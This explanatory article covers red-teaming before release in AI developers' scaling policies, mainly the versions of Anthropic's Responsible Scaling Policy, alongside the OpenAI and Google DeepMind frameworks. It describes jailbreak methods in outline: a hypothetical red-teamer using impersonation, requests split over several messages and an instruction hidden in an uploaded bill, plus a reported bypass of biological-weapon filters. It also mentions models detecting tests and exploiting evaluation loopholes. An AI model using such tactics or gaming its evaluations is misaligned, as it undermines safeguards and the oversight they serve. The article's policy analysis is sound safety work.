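# Red-teaming before release in responsible scaling policies: what it tests, who does it and when it can stop a release

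## Red-teaming and scaling policies explained

Red-teaming is testing in which people or automated systems act as adversaries and try to make an AI model or its safeguards fail. A responsible scaling policy is a document in which an AI developer states which dangerous abilities in a model would call for stronger protection, and what the company will do until that protection exists. Several developers have made red-teaming a condition of release. Under their policies, a sufficiently capable model can't be released until testers have attacked its safeguards and failed to get enough help from it to cause a disaster.

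The policies deal with catastrophes. In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, put the scale at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The usual worry is that a model could help someone build a biological weapon or mount a serious cyberattack. Developers train their models to refuse requests for such help. Separate programs called classifiers screen what users type and what the model answers. Developers also limit who gets access and watch accounts for signs of misuse. These measures are called safeguards, and an input that gets around them is called a jailbreak.

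### Red-teaming and its neighbours

The term "red-teaming" comes from military exercises in which a red team plays the enemy. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as a "structured testing effort" to find weaknesses in an AI system, often with the developers' help and under controlled conditions. That definition is broad enough to cover most testing, and usage has not settled. The lexicon on ai.mil, the US military's AI website, calls it an "evolving term" for any of a number of exercises. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) found no consensus on its scope, its structure or how to judge the results.

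Suppose an electricity company puts a language model on its website to answer customers' questions. The model can look up accounts, but it must never give one customer's address or payment history to somebody else. A red-teamer tries to get the finished assistant to reveal this data. She first claims to be the customer's widow. When that fails, she claims to be a technician outside the house, then spreads the request over ten innocent-looking messages, then hides an instruction inside an uploaded bill. She bases each attempt on how the last one failed. At the end, she reports which methods worked and the wording she used or, if none worked, what she tried in the time she had.

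A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The electricity company's might contain 500 prepared requests, some from account holders and some from impostors, and would produce a percentage score that the company can compare across versions of the assistant. The requests don't change in response to the assistant's answers, so it can score 100 percent and still give way to the widow's story if that story is not among the 500. Scores can also mislead because the training data contains the questions, a problem that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists as data contamination.

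*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that automated attack methods blur the line between red-teaming and safety benchmarking. A tool that runs a stored list of jailbreaks against a model and reports the share that worked is closer to a benchmark, even if its makers call it red-teaming, while a tool that rewrites its attacks after each refusal is doing what a human red-teamer does. Attacks that a red team discovers are also good material for later benchmarks.

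A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, whether or not its safeguards would let a user see it. The electricity company's evaluators would remove the instructions to refuse and test whether the model can retrieve a stranger's record or work out an account number from fragments. If it can't, it needs few safeguards against doing so. Evaluators have to work to get a model's best performance, which the field calls elicitation, because a model that refuses a task can look like one that can't do it. Some capability evaluations are benchmarks, and others are trials with people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes standards for studies that randomly give some participants access to an AI system and compare their performance with that of the rest.

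Red-teaming for release tests a model with its safeguards switched on. A 2023 Anthropic document distinguished this from its capability threshold, which concerned the knowledge and abilities inside the model. Red-teaming was to establish whether the model could cause harm "under realistic circumstances", with refusal training and misuse detection in place. A model can therefore have dangerous capabilities and still pass red-teaming. However, the document used the term inconsistently, also describing planned evaluations of bioweapons capability as a more systematic version of Anthropic's earlier "frontier red-teaming".

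An audit is a formal review of whether an organisation or a system conforms to standards, policies or procedures. The electricity company's auditor would check whether the company ran the tests it had promised, whether the manager who approved the launch had the authority to do so, and whether the published results match the records. She might never use the assistant herself. A company with an unsafe product can pass an audit if its rules were weak and it followed them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for an audit of this kind about once a year, in which an outside reviewer checks compliance with procedure but does not assess substantive outcomes.

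A bug bounty is an open offer to pay people who find flaws. The electricity company could set up dummy accounts and offer a reward to anyone who extracts their data. Anthropic runs such a programme for jailbreaks, with hundreds of participants according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Bounty hunters do much the same work as a hired red team, and they count here as external red-teamers. A hired team, however, has an assignment and a deadline, and must report to the company even when it finds nothing. Bounty hunters choose what to attack and whether to take part, so a lack of submissions may mean that the safeguards are strong or that the reward was too small.

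### How a scaling policy works

The idea of a responsible scaling policy came from ARC Evals, a group that tested models for dangerous abilities and became the independent nonprofit METR in December 2023. Anthropic adopted the first such policy on September 19, 2023, crediting ARC Evals and the researcher Paul Christiano, and ARC Evals published its own description of the idea a week later. By December 2025 there were twelve such policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), under names such as "preparedness framework" and "frontier safety framework".

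"Scaling" here means making models more capable, by any method. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes a policy that states how much capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions continuing would be too dangerous. Such a policy therefore has four linked parts: a capability threshold, the safeguards that the threshold requires, an assessment and a decision.

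METR's own example was biological weapons, where the threshold is the point at which a model could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work. Past that point, the developer needs safeguards that prevent users from getting the model's help with a weapon and prevent thieves from stealing the model and running it without restrictions. Capability evaluation assesses whether the model has reached the threshold, and red-teaming helps assess whether the safeguards are good enough. If the developer cannot stop users from misusing the model, it must not deploy it, even to its own staff. If it cannot prevent theft, it must secure the model as well as it can and build no more models with such capabilities until its security is adequate.

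This design is attractive because it is conditional. METR hoped it would suit both people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it was too early to worry, because development would halt only where dangerous capabilities appeared. The design depends on accurate evaluations, and METR warned at the time that the science of evaluation was very new.

Anthropic's experience supports the warning. Its first policy called for an evaluation every time a model's effective compute (roughly, the computing power used to train it, adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold. The tests were meant to trigger at a sixfold margin below the level of real concern, so that training could not overshoot the threshold between checks. A year later, Anthropic acknowledged in its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) that it had not built the tests in one domain to establish that margin,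 because its techniques could not predict it with confidence. In February 2026 it added that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research had come to require more subjective judgement than it would like. In practice, whether a model has crossed a threshold is often a matter of argument among experts.

Competition can make it harder for a developer to keep to its own limits. METR's 2023 text allowed a developer to continue past those limits if rivals' scaling was dangerous enough, provided that it had exhausted other remedies and told its staff, its board and the government that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 for related reasons, and now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

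Not every policy of this kind has all of these elements. All twelve in METR's comparison describe safeguards for deployed models, but only nine set capability thresholds. Nine state conditions for halting a deployment, while those of Cohere, Magic and NVIDIA do not. A published safety framework therefore may not include anything that could stop a model's release.

### Why test before release

A hosted model runs on the developer's machines and users reach it over the internet, so the developer can fix some problems after release, as software companies constantly do. The developer can, for example, tighten a classifier overnight or switch the model off. But somebody who extracts instructions for a weapon on the second day still has them after the repair.

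Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. Once a developer posts them for download, it can't recall or update the copies, so only testing before release can change the decision to release an open-weight model. People who download the weights can also retrain the model until it stops refusing requests. Anthropic judged in 2023 that this would almost certainly cost less than 1 percent of what the original training cost. It concluded that a model above the company's threshold might be unable to pass red-teaming if the testers had the weights, as the public would.

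Even with hosted models, a developer has fewer options once customers depend on the product. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, if a model in training proved too dangerous, the company was to lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them. If it discovered that it had underestimated a model already on sale, it was to stop taking new customers for that model, look for serious risks among the existing ones, and in an emergency add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving them.

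Testing before deployment has changed what companies release. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 after such tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic went further in November 2026, pausing the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of misuse depends on the safeguards developers build "and how they test them".

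Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities could go undetected until after release, because models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A red team is also much smaller than the public who will use the model. Developers that test before release therefore have reason to keep testing afterwards.

### The five parts of a release condition

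A rule that makes release depend on red-teaming must specify what triggers the testing, what the testers examine, what counts as passing, who decides, and what happens after a failure. If any one of these is vague, the others can become ineffective.

The trigger is what brings the rule into force. For the electricity company, it might be the assistant gaining access to customer records. In a scaling policy, it is typically a capability threshold, but it could also be a new version of the model or a new way of accessing it, such as a service that lets customers retrain it. When the trigger is a capability threshold, red-teaming depends on an earlier evaluation and won't happen if the evaluators underrate the model.

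Testers may examine the model alone, the model with its classifiers, or the complete product with account monitoring. Results from one do not carry over to another. For example, if an electricity company tests its website chat and then launches a telephone version, it has not tested the product it is launching.

The pass criterion is the result that red-teaming must produce. A company that promises only to red-team the assistant before launch has not set one, so it could find forty leaks and launch anyway without breaking its promise. In 2023, Anthropic distinguished between merely committing to do red-teaming and showing that red-teamers could not elicit catastrophic help. A usable criterion might be that five experienced testers, given forty hours each, extract no record from any dummy account. The company chooses the number of testers and hours, so it can set them low if it is in a hurry.

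The people who review the test results and decide what to do about them need not be the people who did the testing. Under the version of Anthropic's policy in force since July 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, ordinarily make the final decision on a risk assessment and the deployment plans based on it. The decision therefore stays inside the company, and one of the two people making it is also responsible for the company's revenue.

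If a model fails red-teaming, the developer may repair the safeguards and test again, restrict the model to a small group of vetted users, or shelve it. A policy can also let the developer release the model anyway with an explanation. If the policy requires a repair but doesn't specify how to retest, the developer could block only the prompts that got past the safeguards, test those same prompts again, and release the model without fixing the underlying weakness.

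## Red-teaming as a release condition in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, in three generations that each give red-teaming a different role. Under version 1.0, a sufficiently dangerous model had to pass red-teaming before the company could deploy it. Versions 2.0 to 2.2 made red-teaming one of seven requirements for deployment. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has continued red-teaming as a routine activity but no longer ties a release to a particular result. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and was still the latest version listed when Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2.

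| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 (2024 to 2025) | Versions 3.0 to 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model reaches AI Safety Level 3 | Anthropic cannot rule out that a model would significantly help novices make weapons of mass destruction | None: red-teaming goes on continuously |
| What testers examine | Every form in which Anthropic deploys the model, with safeguards on | Systems open to general users | Safeguards already in use |
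| Pass criterion | Experts fail to get help that significantly enables a catastrophe | Realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get such help consistently | No fixed result; Anthropic argues its case in Risk Reports |
| Who decides | No named person | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, plus the board and a trust if the case relies on comparison with rivals |
| After a failure | No deployment | Interim measures or, failing those, withdrawal | An explanation; a promised delay in two scenarios only |

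### Version 1.0: experts must try and fail

Anthropic's first policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. The company placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. It would also qualify if it passed half of a set of tasks testing whether it could survive and copy itself without human help.

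Before Anthropic deployed an ASL-3 model, world-class experts working with prompt engineers had to attack it. Anthropic could deploy the model only if the experts could not extract information that was sophisticated, accurate, useful and detailed enough, often enough, to significantly enable a catastrophe. Frequency matters because a model that gives one correct instruction among a hundred wrong ones is of little use to somebody who can't tell them apart. Anthropic expected specialists in the threat concerned, rather than students or generalists, to spend at least many dozens of hours on each topic. It might also run controlled experiments in which it gave the model to some people with the skills of real attackers but not to others, and compared how far each group got.

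Anthropic therefore had to hold the model back if the experts succeeded. It committed to planning its finances so that it could afford a long delay between training and deployment, and it expected its ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might start to matter within a year or two.

The condition still had gaps. Anthropic did not quantify "significantly enables" or say who would judge whether the experts had failed. Its board could amend the policy. The company also reserved the right to loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help in the defence. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would explain its decision publicly as far as possible.

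### Versions 2.0 to 2.2: one requirement among seven

After a year under the first policy, Anthropic acknowledged several small breaches. One round of evaluations finished three days late, and some tests left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or picking the best of several attempts. The company concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of its compliance. In October 2024 it replaced many of its specific requirements with descriptions of what its safeguards had to achieve.

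A model now triggered the deployment requirements if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model lacked this ability, it had to act as though the model had it. The threshold for automating AI research required tighter security and an argument about the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own, but not red-teaming of the deployed product.

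Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to map the ways an adversary could misuse the system, build several layers of defence and carry out red-teaming. It also had to fix jailbreaks promptly and monitor the system against evidence it had specified in advance. The remaining two requirements covered models running on a partner's platform and versions with weaker safeguards for trusted users.

Red-teaming had to show that attackers with realistic access and resources were "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" help that would greatly increase their ability to cause a catastrophe, relative to other available tools. In 2023 the criterion had been whether particular experts failed, which people could observe, but now the experts' results were evidence for a prediction about attackers. The threshold also rose from help that "significantly" enabled misuse to help that "greatly" increased the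 danger. The wording didn't specify whether a rival's poorly guarded model counted as an available tool. In its first policy, Anthropic had excluded other companies' language models from its baseline to avoid a race to the bottom in which each developer could cite another's dangerous model to justify its own.

In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic declined to specify the number of hours, the testers' level of access or the threshold for passing. It reasoned that a principled threshold would depend on other safeguards, such as the quality of its monitoring and how fast it could respond to jailbreaks. This reasoning has some merit, because a jailbreak that takes an expert a month to find and that monitoring detects within an hour is less dangerous than one that takes a day to find and goes unnoticed for a year. But without a threshold, nobody outside the company could predict which result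 would block a release, or check afterwards whether a result should have blocked one.

The second generation also required red-teaming for fewer uses. In its summary of the changes, Anthropic said that systems for general access would still have to pass intensive red-teaming. It would instead rely on access controls and monitoring for internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted users.

Version 2 was clearer than the previous version about who decides. Staff compiled a Safeguards Report arguing that the company had met the standard, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and the evidence for it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of Anthropic's directors.

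If the safeguards fell short, the same two people could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. Anthropic's examples were blocking some of the model's answers, passing questions on a sensitive subject to a less capable model and making automated monitoring more sensitive. Anthropic would choose whichever of the sufficiently safe measures changed the customer's experience least. If no such measure worked, it would replace the model with one below the threshold, though it expected to do this rarely.

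### The first activation: Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first applied the version 2 condition in May 2025, when it activated ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4. Holden Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company acted because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of the model helping novices build a weapon was low. It had not established that the model could do this. Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy and later led its rewrite.

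Anthropic had been preparing the safeguards since at least October 2024, when it published a plan with four layers: different levels of user access, real-time classifiers, slower and more thorough checks of what the model had produced, and a procedure for detecting and patching new jailbreaks. Making this work involved much of the company. Karnofsky writes that engineers had to fit the classifiers into the product and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, rule on requests for exemptions, and make sure that partners selling access to the models ran the same protections. He doubts that all this would have happened without the policy.

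The published Safeguards Report explained to the board and the public why Anthropic believed that it met the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, found that writing it showed the company much more clearly where it was weakest and which safeguards its argument depended on most. The report also affected later decisions, because when staff considered exempting a customer from a classifier or changing how the classifiers worked, somebody would often point out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. However, Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and two of its own executives decided whether the argument was good enough.

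Later attacks showed the limits of that case. In the discussion below Karnofsky's post, an outside tester reported that a team had got past the filters on biological weapons with about 40 person-hours of work. The team told Anthropic, and a patch followed. Another participant pointed out that the UK AI Security Institute had needed many months to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests. So a competent team could quickly get past safeguards that satisfied the condition, but an attacker who needed help with every stage of a weapons project might have had a much harder time.

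Anthropic also changed the standard in the month it first had to meet it. Version 2.2 took effect on May 14, 2025, while all of Anthropic's models were still at ASL-2. It kept the red-teaming requirement but narrowed the matching security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic argued that few employees could carry out such a theft, and that wide access to an unguarded model was more likely to come from a universal jailbreak. That may well be right, but a company that writes its own release conditions can revise them when they are about to apply.

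### Versions 3.0 to 3.4: arguments and reports

In February 2026, Anthropic stopped listing controls for future capability levels because it had come to find such lists too rigid. It now describes the kind of argument a developer should be able to make about the risks of its models. Many of its former requirements became recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't promise to follow alone.

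Anthropic's current policy keeps some unconditional commitments. For models that could significantly help novices make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, which it developed in response to the earlier policy's jailbreak requirements. They also include red-teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence, which it uses to continually assess the danger of jailbreaks. The minimum robustness for classifiers is the closest the current policy comes to a pass criterion, but Anthropic does not state what red-team result would show that a classifier had fallen below it. Anthropic also set a goal of making its internal red-teaming better at finding jailbreaks than all its bug-bounty participants combined, and declared that goal complete in October 2026.

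The main document is now the Risk Report, which appears every three to six months and covers all of the company's public models and some internal ones. It describes how each model could contribute to a catastrophe, the evidence about what the model can do, the safeguards in place and the risk that remains. It must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, for example, uses eight numbered claims to argue that the company's models are unlikely to cause a disaster by pursuing goals of their own. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A list of limitations follows, along with Claude's own review of the assessment.

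A Safeguards Report had to conclude that the company met a standard before Anthropic could deploy the model without some other protection. Anthropic can now go ahead even if a Risk Report concludes that the risk is high. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide, and they inform the board and the Trust afterwards. The board and the Trust must approve the report only if the decision relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models make Anthropic's own contribution to the danger relatively small. Anthropic can also release a model between Risk Reports, but if the model is significantly more capable, the company publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks.

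Appendix A, which covers three scenarios, still includes promises to delay. If Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has such an argument or loses its lead. If all competitors with highly capable models can make such strong arguments, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. If a competitor merely introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay anything.

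The definition of "highly capable" is demanding. Anthropic will apply it when its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or when the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly come from automating research. The definition does not cover weapons, so if a red team broke the classifiers that guard against biological weapons, Appendix A would not by itself require Anthropic to postpone a release. It would also not require a delay if Anthropic were level with two competitors and one of them were careless, because Anthropic would have no clear lead and not all its competitors would be safe.

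It is hard to tell whether either promise now applies. In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a short AI-written item on a Swedish news site. If that part is the threshold for automated research, Anthropic's models count as highly capable, and its obligation to delay depends on how it judges its rivals. Anthropic can also delay voluntarily, which it made explicit in version 3.1. Eadicicco reports that it paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026.

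### Four premises behind a binding condition

The case for making release depend on red-teaming, with no exceptions, needs four premises:

1. Releasing the model could cause a catastrophe.
2. Red-teaming can reveal this in time.
3. A failed test will really stop the release.
4. One company's delay lowers the total risk.

A release could plausibly cause a catastrophe, but this is hard to establish for any particular model. By February 2026, Anthropic's models were passing most of the biology tests that it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high, since a model can answer questions about a pathogen without being much help to somebody trying to make one. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous, especially because more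 powerful models had appeared by the time it was complete. A release condition can still work under this uncertainty because it requires only the possibility of a catastrophe, as the cautious trigger in version 2 of the policy did. The uncertainty is a bigger problem for persuading other companies and governments to act, which was one of the policy's original purposes.

Red-teaming reveals a danger in time only if testers find what attackers would find before the attackers do. If they find no weakness, that shows only that those particular testers failed in the time they had. One critic who responded to Karnofsky estimated that anyone could jailbreak any model with about ten hours of effort, a tiny fraction of the time a bioweapons project would take. Others replied that the critic's main example concerned a chemical weapon, which the classifiers did not cover at the time, and that an attacker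 who has to send many requests while searching for a jailbreak gives the company many chances to notice. The critic then conceded that the estimate might be wrong. For a hosted model, the most defensible assumption is the more modest one that red-teaming finds the easier attacks before release and monitoring catches many of the others before they do much harm. That assumption supports version 2's combination of requirements better than version 1's reliance on a single exercise.

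No public case has shown whether a failed test will stop a release. In May 2025 Anthropic concluded that it had met its standard, so nobody learned what it would have done otherwise. Karnofsky does not believe that any leading company will pause or significantly slow its AI development because of a voluntary policy of this kind. The AI governance researchers Williams and Freund (2026), in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, had also thought Anthropic unlikely to pause. Yet holding a model back for a few weeks while engineers repair a classifier is far less disruptive than halting development, so a company might accept the delay even if it would refuse to halt development.

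A release condition can also change a developer's behaviour without blocking a release. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's researchers prioritised the Constitutional Classifiers largely because the policy pressured them to defend against jailbreaks. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an early essay in favour of such policies, had predicted this urgency and a greater chance of a pause if protections came too slowly. It did not present voluntary commitments as a substitute for regulation.

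The same pressure can bias the capability evaluations. As Anthropic began to prepare for the levels above ASL-3, its policy seemed to require safeguards that it saw no way of building in time, and Karnofsky felt an "enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models lacked the relevant capabilities. He does not think the company made unreasonable judgements as a result. But when a finding would trigger requirements that a company doesn't expect to meet, the people who run the evaluations have a reason to prefer the opposite finding. Under version 2, a finding that a model was safely below the threshold meant that the red-teaming requirement never applied.

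How much one company's delay reduces total risk depends on its rivals. If only Anthropic has a model that could help build a weapon, holding it back keeps that help away from everyone. If two other companies already sell equally capable models with weak safeguards, attackers will use those, and the delay achieves much less. In 2026, Anthropic challenged the premise that one company's delay reduces total risk regardless of what its rivals do.

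### Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite

Anthropic described the difficulty as a collective action problem. If one developer paused to add safeguards while others kept training and deploying models without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

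In its announcement, Anthropic gave two further reasons. The government action it had hoped for had not happened by then, because politicians had come to favour competitiveness and growth over regulation. The protections its policy implied for more capable models might also be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND said that security against the most capable state attackers is not currently possible and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher levels to be easy to meet, but it judged that this would defeat their purpose.

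These reasons are stronger against a promise to halt development for years than against a promise to hold back one model until its safeguards pass a test. Anthropic says it put the ASL-3 safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost. A developer that postpones a release loses sales and perhaps customers, but can still use the model for research in the meantime. The collective action problem therefore only partly explains why Anthropic dropped the red-teaming condition for models that could help make weapons, and the company's dislike of rigid lists of controls explains more.

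Amodei's more recent essay is also in tension with the idea that one company can do little. Amodei argues that when many developers can build powerful AI, how they build it "matters enormously". In October 2026 Anthropic went further and announced plans for a policy framework on the pace of AI development, which it aims to have by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). It reasoned that rules against deploying dangerous models may need to be paired with measures on how fast research proceeds.

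### The dispute over the rewrite

Karnofsky defended the new policy at length on the day it appeared, stressing that the views were his own. He had helped METR develop the original idea in 2023, and he maintains that a voluntary pause by one company was never a main goal. He wanted policies that would make companies work urgently on safeguards, give regulators practices to copy and build agreement about the risks. METR's original text had an escape clause in case rivals rushed ahead. Karnofsky now thinks the text overestimated how clearly evaluations would show when models had become dangerous. A company may spend years unable to show that its models are safe or to convince anyone that they are dangerous. He expects that a company that paused during that time would look alarmist while its competitors gained money and staff.

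He argues more broadly that commitments should be hard but realistic. Resistance to jailbreaks was an ambitious target, and the company achieved it. Protection against state-backed thieves was not achievable on the expected timetable, so in his view the requirement distorted plans without making anyone safer. He would rather have a published list of such hard but realistic goals. He believes that embarrassment over missing them will motivate staff nearly as well as the threat of a halt, though he admits that this is an open question.

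The bitterest objection is that Anthropic broke its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says the company abandoned a commitment not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. One critic who answered Karnofsky recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had said that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Ulysses was tied so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI developers, wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. A reader of Mowshowitz's piece asked where Yudkowsky had called the policy empty beforehand.

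Karnofsky answers that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might. He accepts that people could easily get another impression, and that Anthropic is responsible for this. The record supports both points. Williams and Freund show that the escape clause in version 1 covered only an extreme emergency, while version 2 broadened it to any case in which another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. But the broader clause was in a footnote, while the policy's introduction described a public commitment not to deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

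Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher whose earlier comments the critic had quoted, replied that he had only been explaining when the policy called for a pause, and that the text had made those conditions clear. The critic compared this to a website that promises never to share its users' private messages, then amends its privacy policy a week later and shares them. The comparison exaggerates the speed of the change, since Karnofsky had spent a year arguing for it inside the company. But it identifies a weakness in any release condition that the developer can amend. Outsiders need to know how hard the condition is to change as well as what it requires.

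Williams and Freund began with a negative view of the rewrite and became more favourable as they studied it. They still think that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have been a visible breach and attracted scrutiny. If Anthropic instead acknowledges high risk in a Risk Report and justifies the release anyway, it is unlikely to face the same scrutiny. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without adopting the new reports. And they argue that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

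In Anthropic's favour, they note that it has not lowered any protection already in place, and that its Risk Reports cover internal models and explain the reasoning behind decisions in a way that no other leading developer matches. They prefer an open change of policy to either keeping the promise and falling behind, or keeping it on paper and invoking the escape clause when the time came. The second option would have given Anthropic a reason to understate how much its models added to the danger. Karnofsky had also considered waiting for the escape clause, but rejected the idea because he thought other companies would learn that they could scrap such commitments whenever they became inconvenient.

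Neither defence addresses a narrower complaint, that Anthropic could have dropped its promise to pause development and still kept a firm condition on release. Williams and Freund suggest requiring board approval to deploy any model above a certain level of capability. They expect the drawbacks to be relatively small. This would give people who do not run the company day to day a say in the decision, though it would not restore the 2023 red-teaming test. Karnofsky prefers to rely on outsiders comparing the Risk Reports that different companies publish. There are few reports to compare so far, and Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact.

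## The condition in other developers' frameworks

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both commit to holding back a dangerous model until its safeguards are good enough, but neither makes release depend on red-teamers trying and failing to break those safeguards. Both treat red-teaming as one possible source of evidence, bring in outside testers when they see fit, and judge the results internally. Both let a rival's weaker safeguards count in favour of a release.

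OpenAI's main framework is the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2 of which dates from April 15, 2025. In May 2026, the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets Californian and European law. OpenAI (2026) wrote at the time that the older document "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the *Preparedness Framework*, but no successor had appeared by November. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on April 17, 2026, and still listed it as the latest version in July.

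| | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Optional: one of several "potential" ways to assess safeguards | Optional: an example of evidence that can supplement automated tests | Optional: testing is required, with red-teaming as an example |
| Outside testers | Optional: if OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it, and "when available and feasible" | Optional: OpenAI "may solicit" outside input | Optional: outside experts "as needed" |
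| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of an internal group; the board can reverse the decision | The same people | An unnamed "governance function" |
| After a failure | No deployment until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | No deployment unless further measures reduce the risk enough | No external deployment until the governance function finds the remaining risk acceptable |
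| If a rival has weaker safeguards | OpenAI may lower its requirements, on three conditions | No such clause | Counts as a factor in judging the risk of misuse |

### From test scores to release at OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives people with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI will not deploy a High model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development.

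Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that seems good at troubleshooting laboratory work. Staff first run automated tests on a version that almost never refuses. Each test has a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders.

The group can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive". A deep dive may include red-teaming by human experts, laboratory studies or work by outside evaluators. It checks what the model can do, so the red team is helping to evaluate capabilities and not yet attacking the safeguards. If the automated scores stay low, the group can recommend no further action, and the model can go on sale without a red team having tested it.

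If the model is rated High, staff list the plausible ways it could lead to severe harm and choose safeguards against each. For each safeguard, they also decide how to measure its effectiveness and how effective it must be. They record this in a Safeguards Report, along with an estimate of the remaining risk and any notable limitations.

OpenAI accepts three kinds of argument that malicious users won't cause the harm: the model resists jailbreaks, monitoring catches misuse before it gets far, or only trusted people have access. An appendix suggests evidence for each. For resistance to jailbreaks, it lists automated and expert red-teaming that measures "success per resources" (how often attackers succeed relative to their effort), bug bounties, and the number of jailbreaks seen in earlier deployments. OpenAI warns against treating the appendix as a checklist. It could therefore release a High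 model to a small group of vetted biologists based on identity checks, without any red-teaming of the model's refusals.

The framework also allows OpenAI to reuse safeguards from one deployment to the next, and the company expects most deployments to need little new stress-testing. This makes sense for a minor update, but a good red-team result becomes weaker evidence as attackers invent new jailbreaks.

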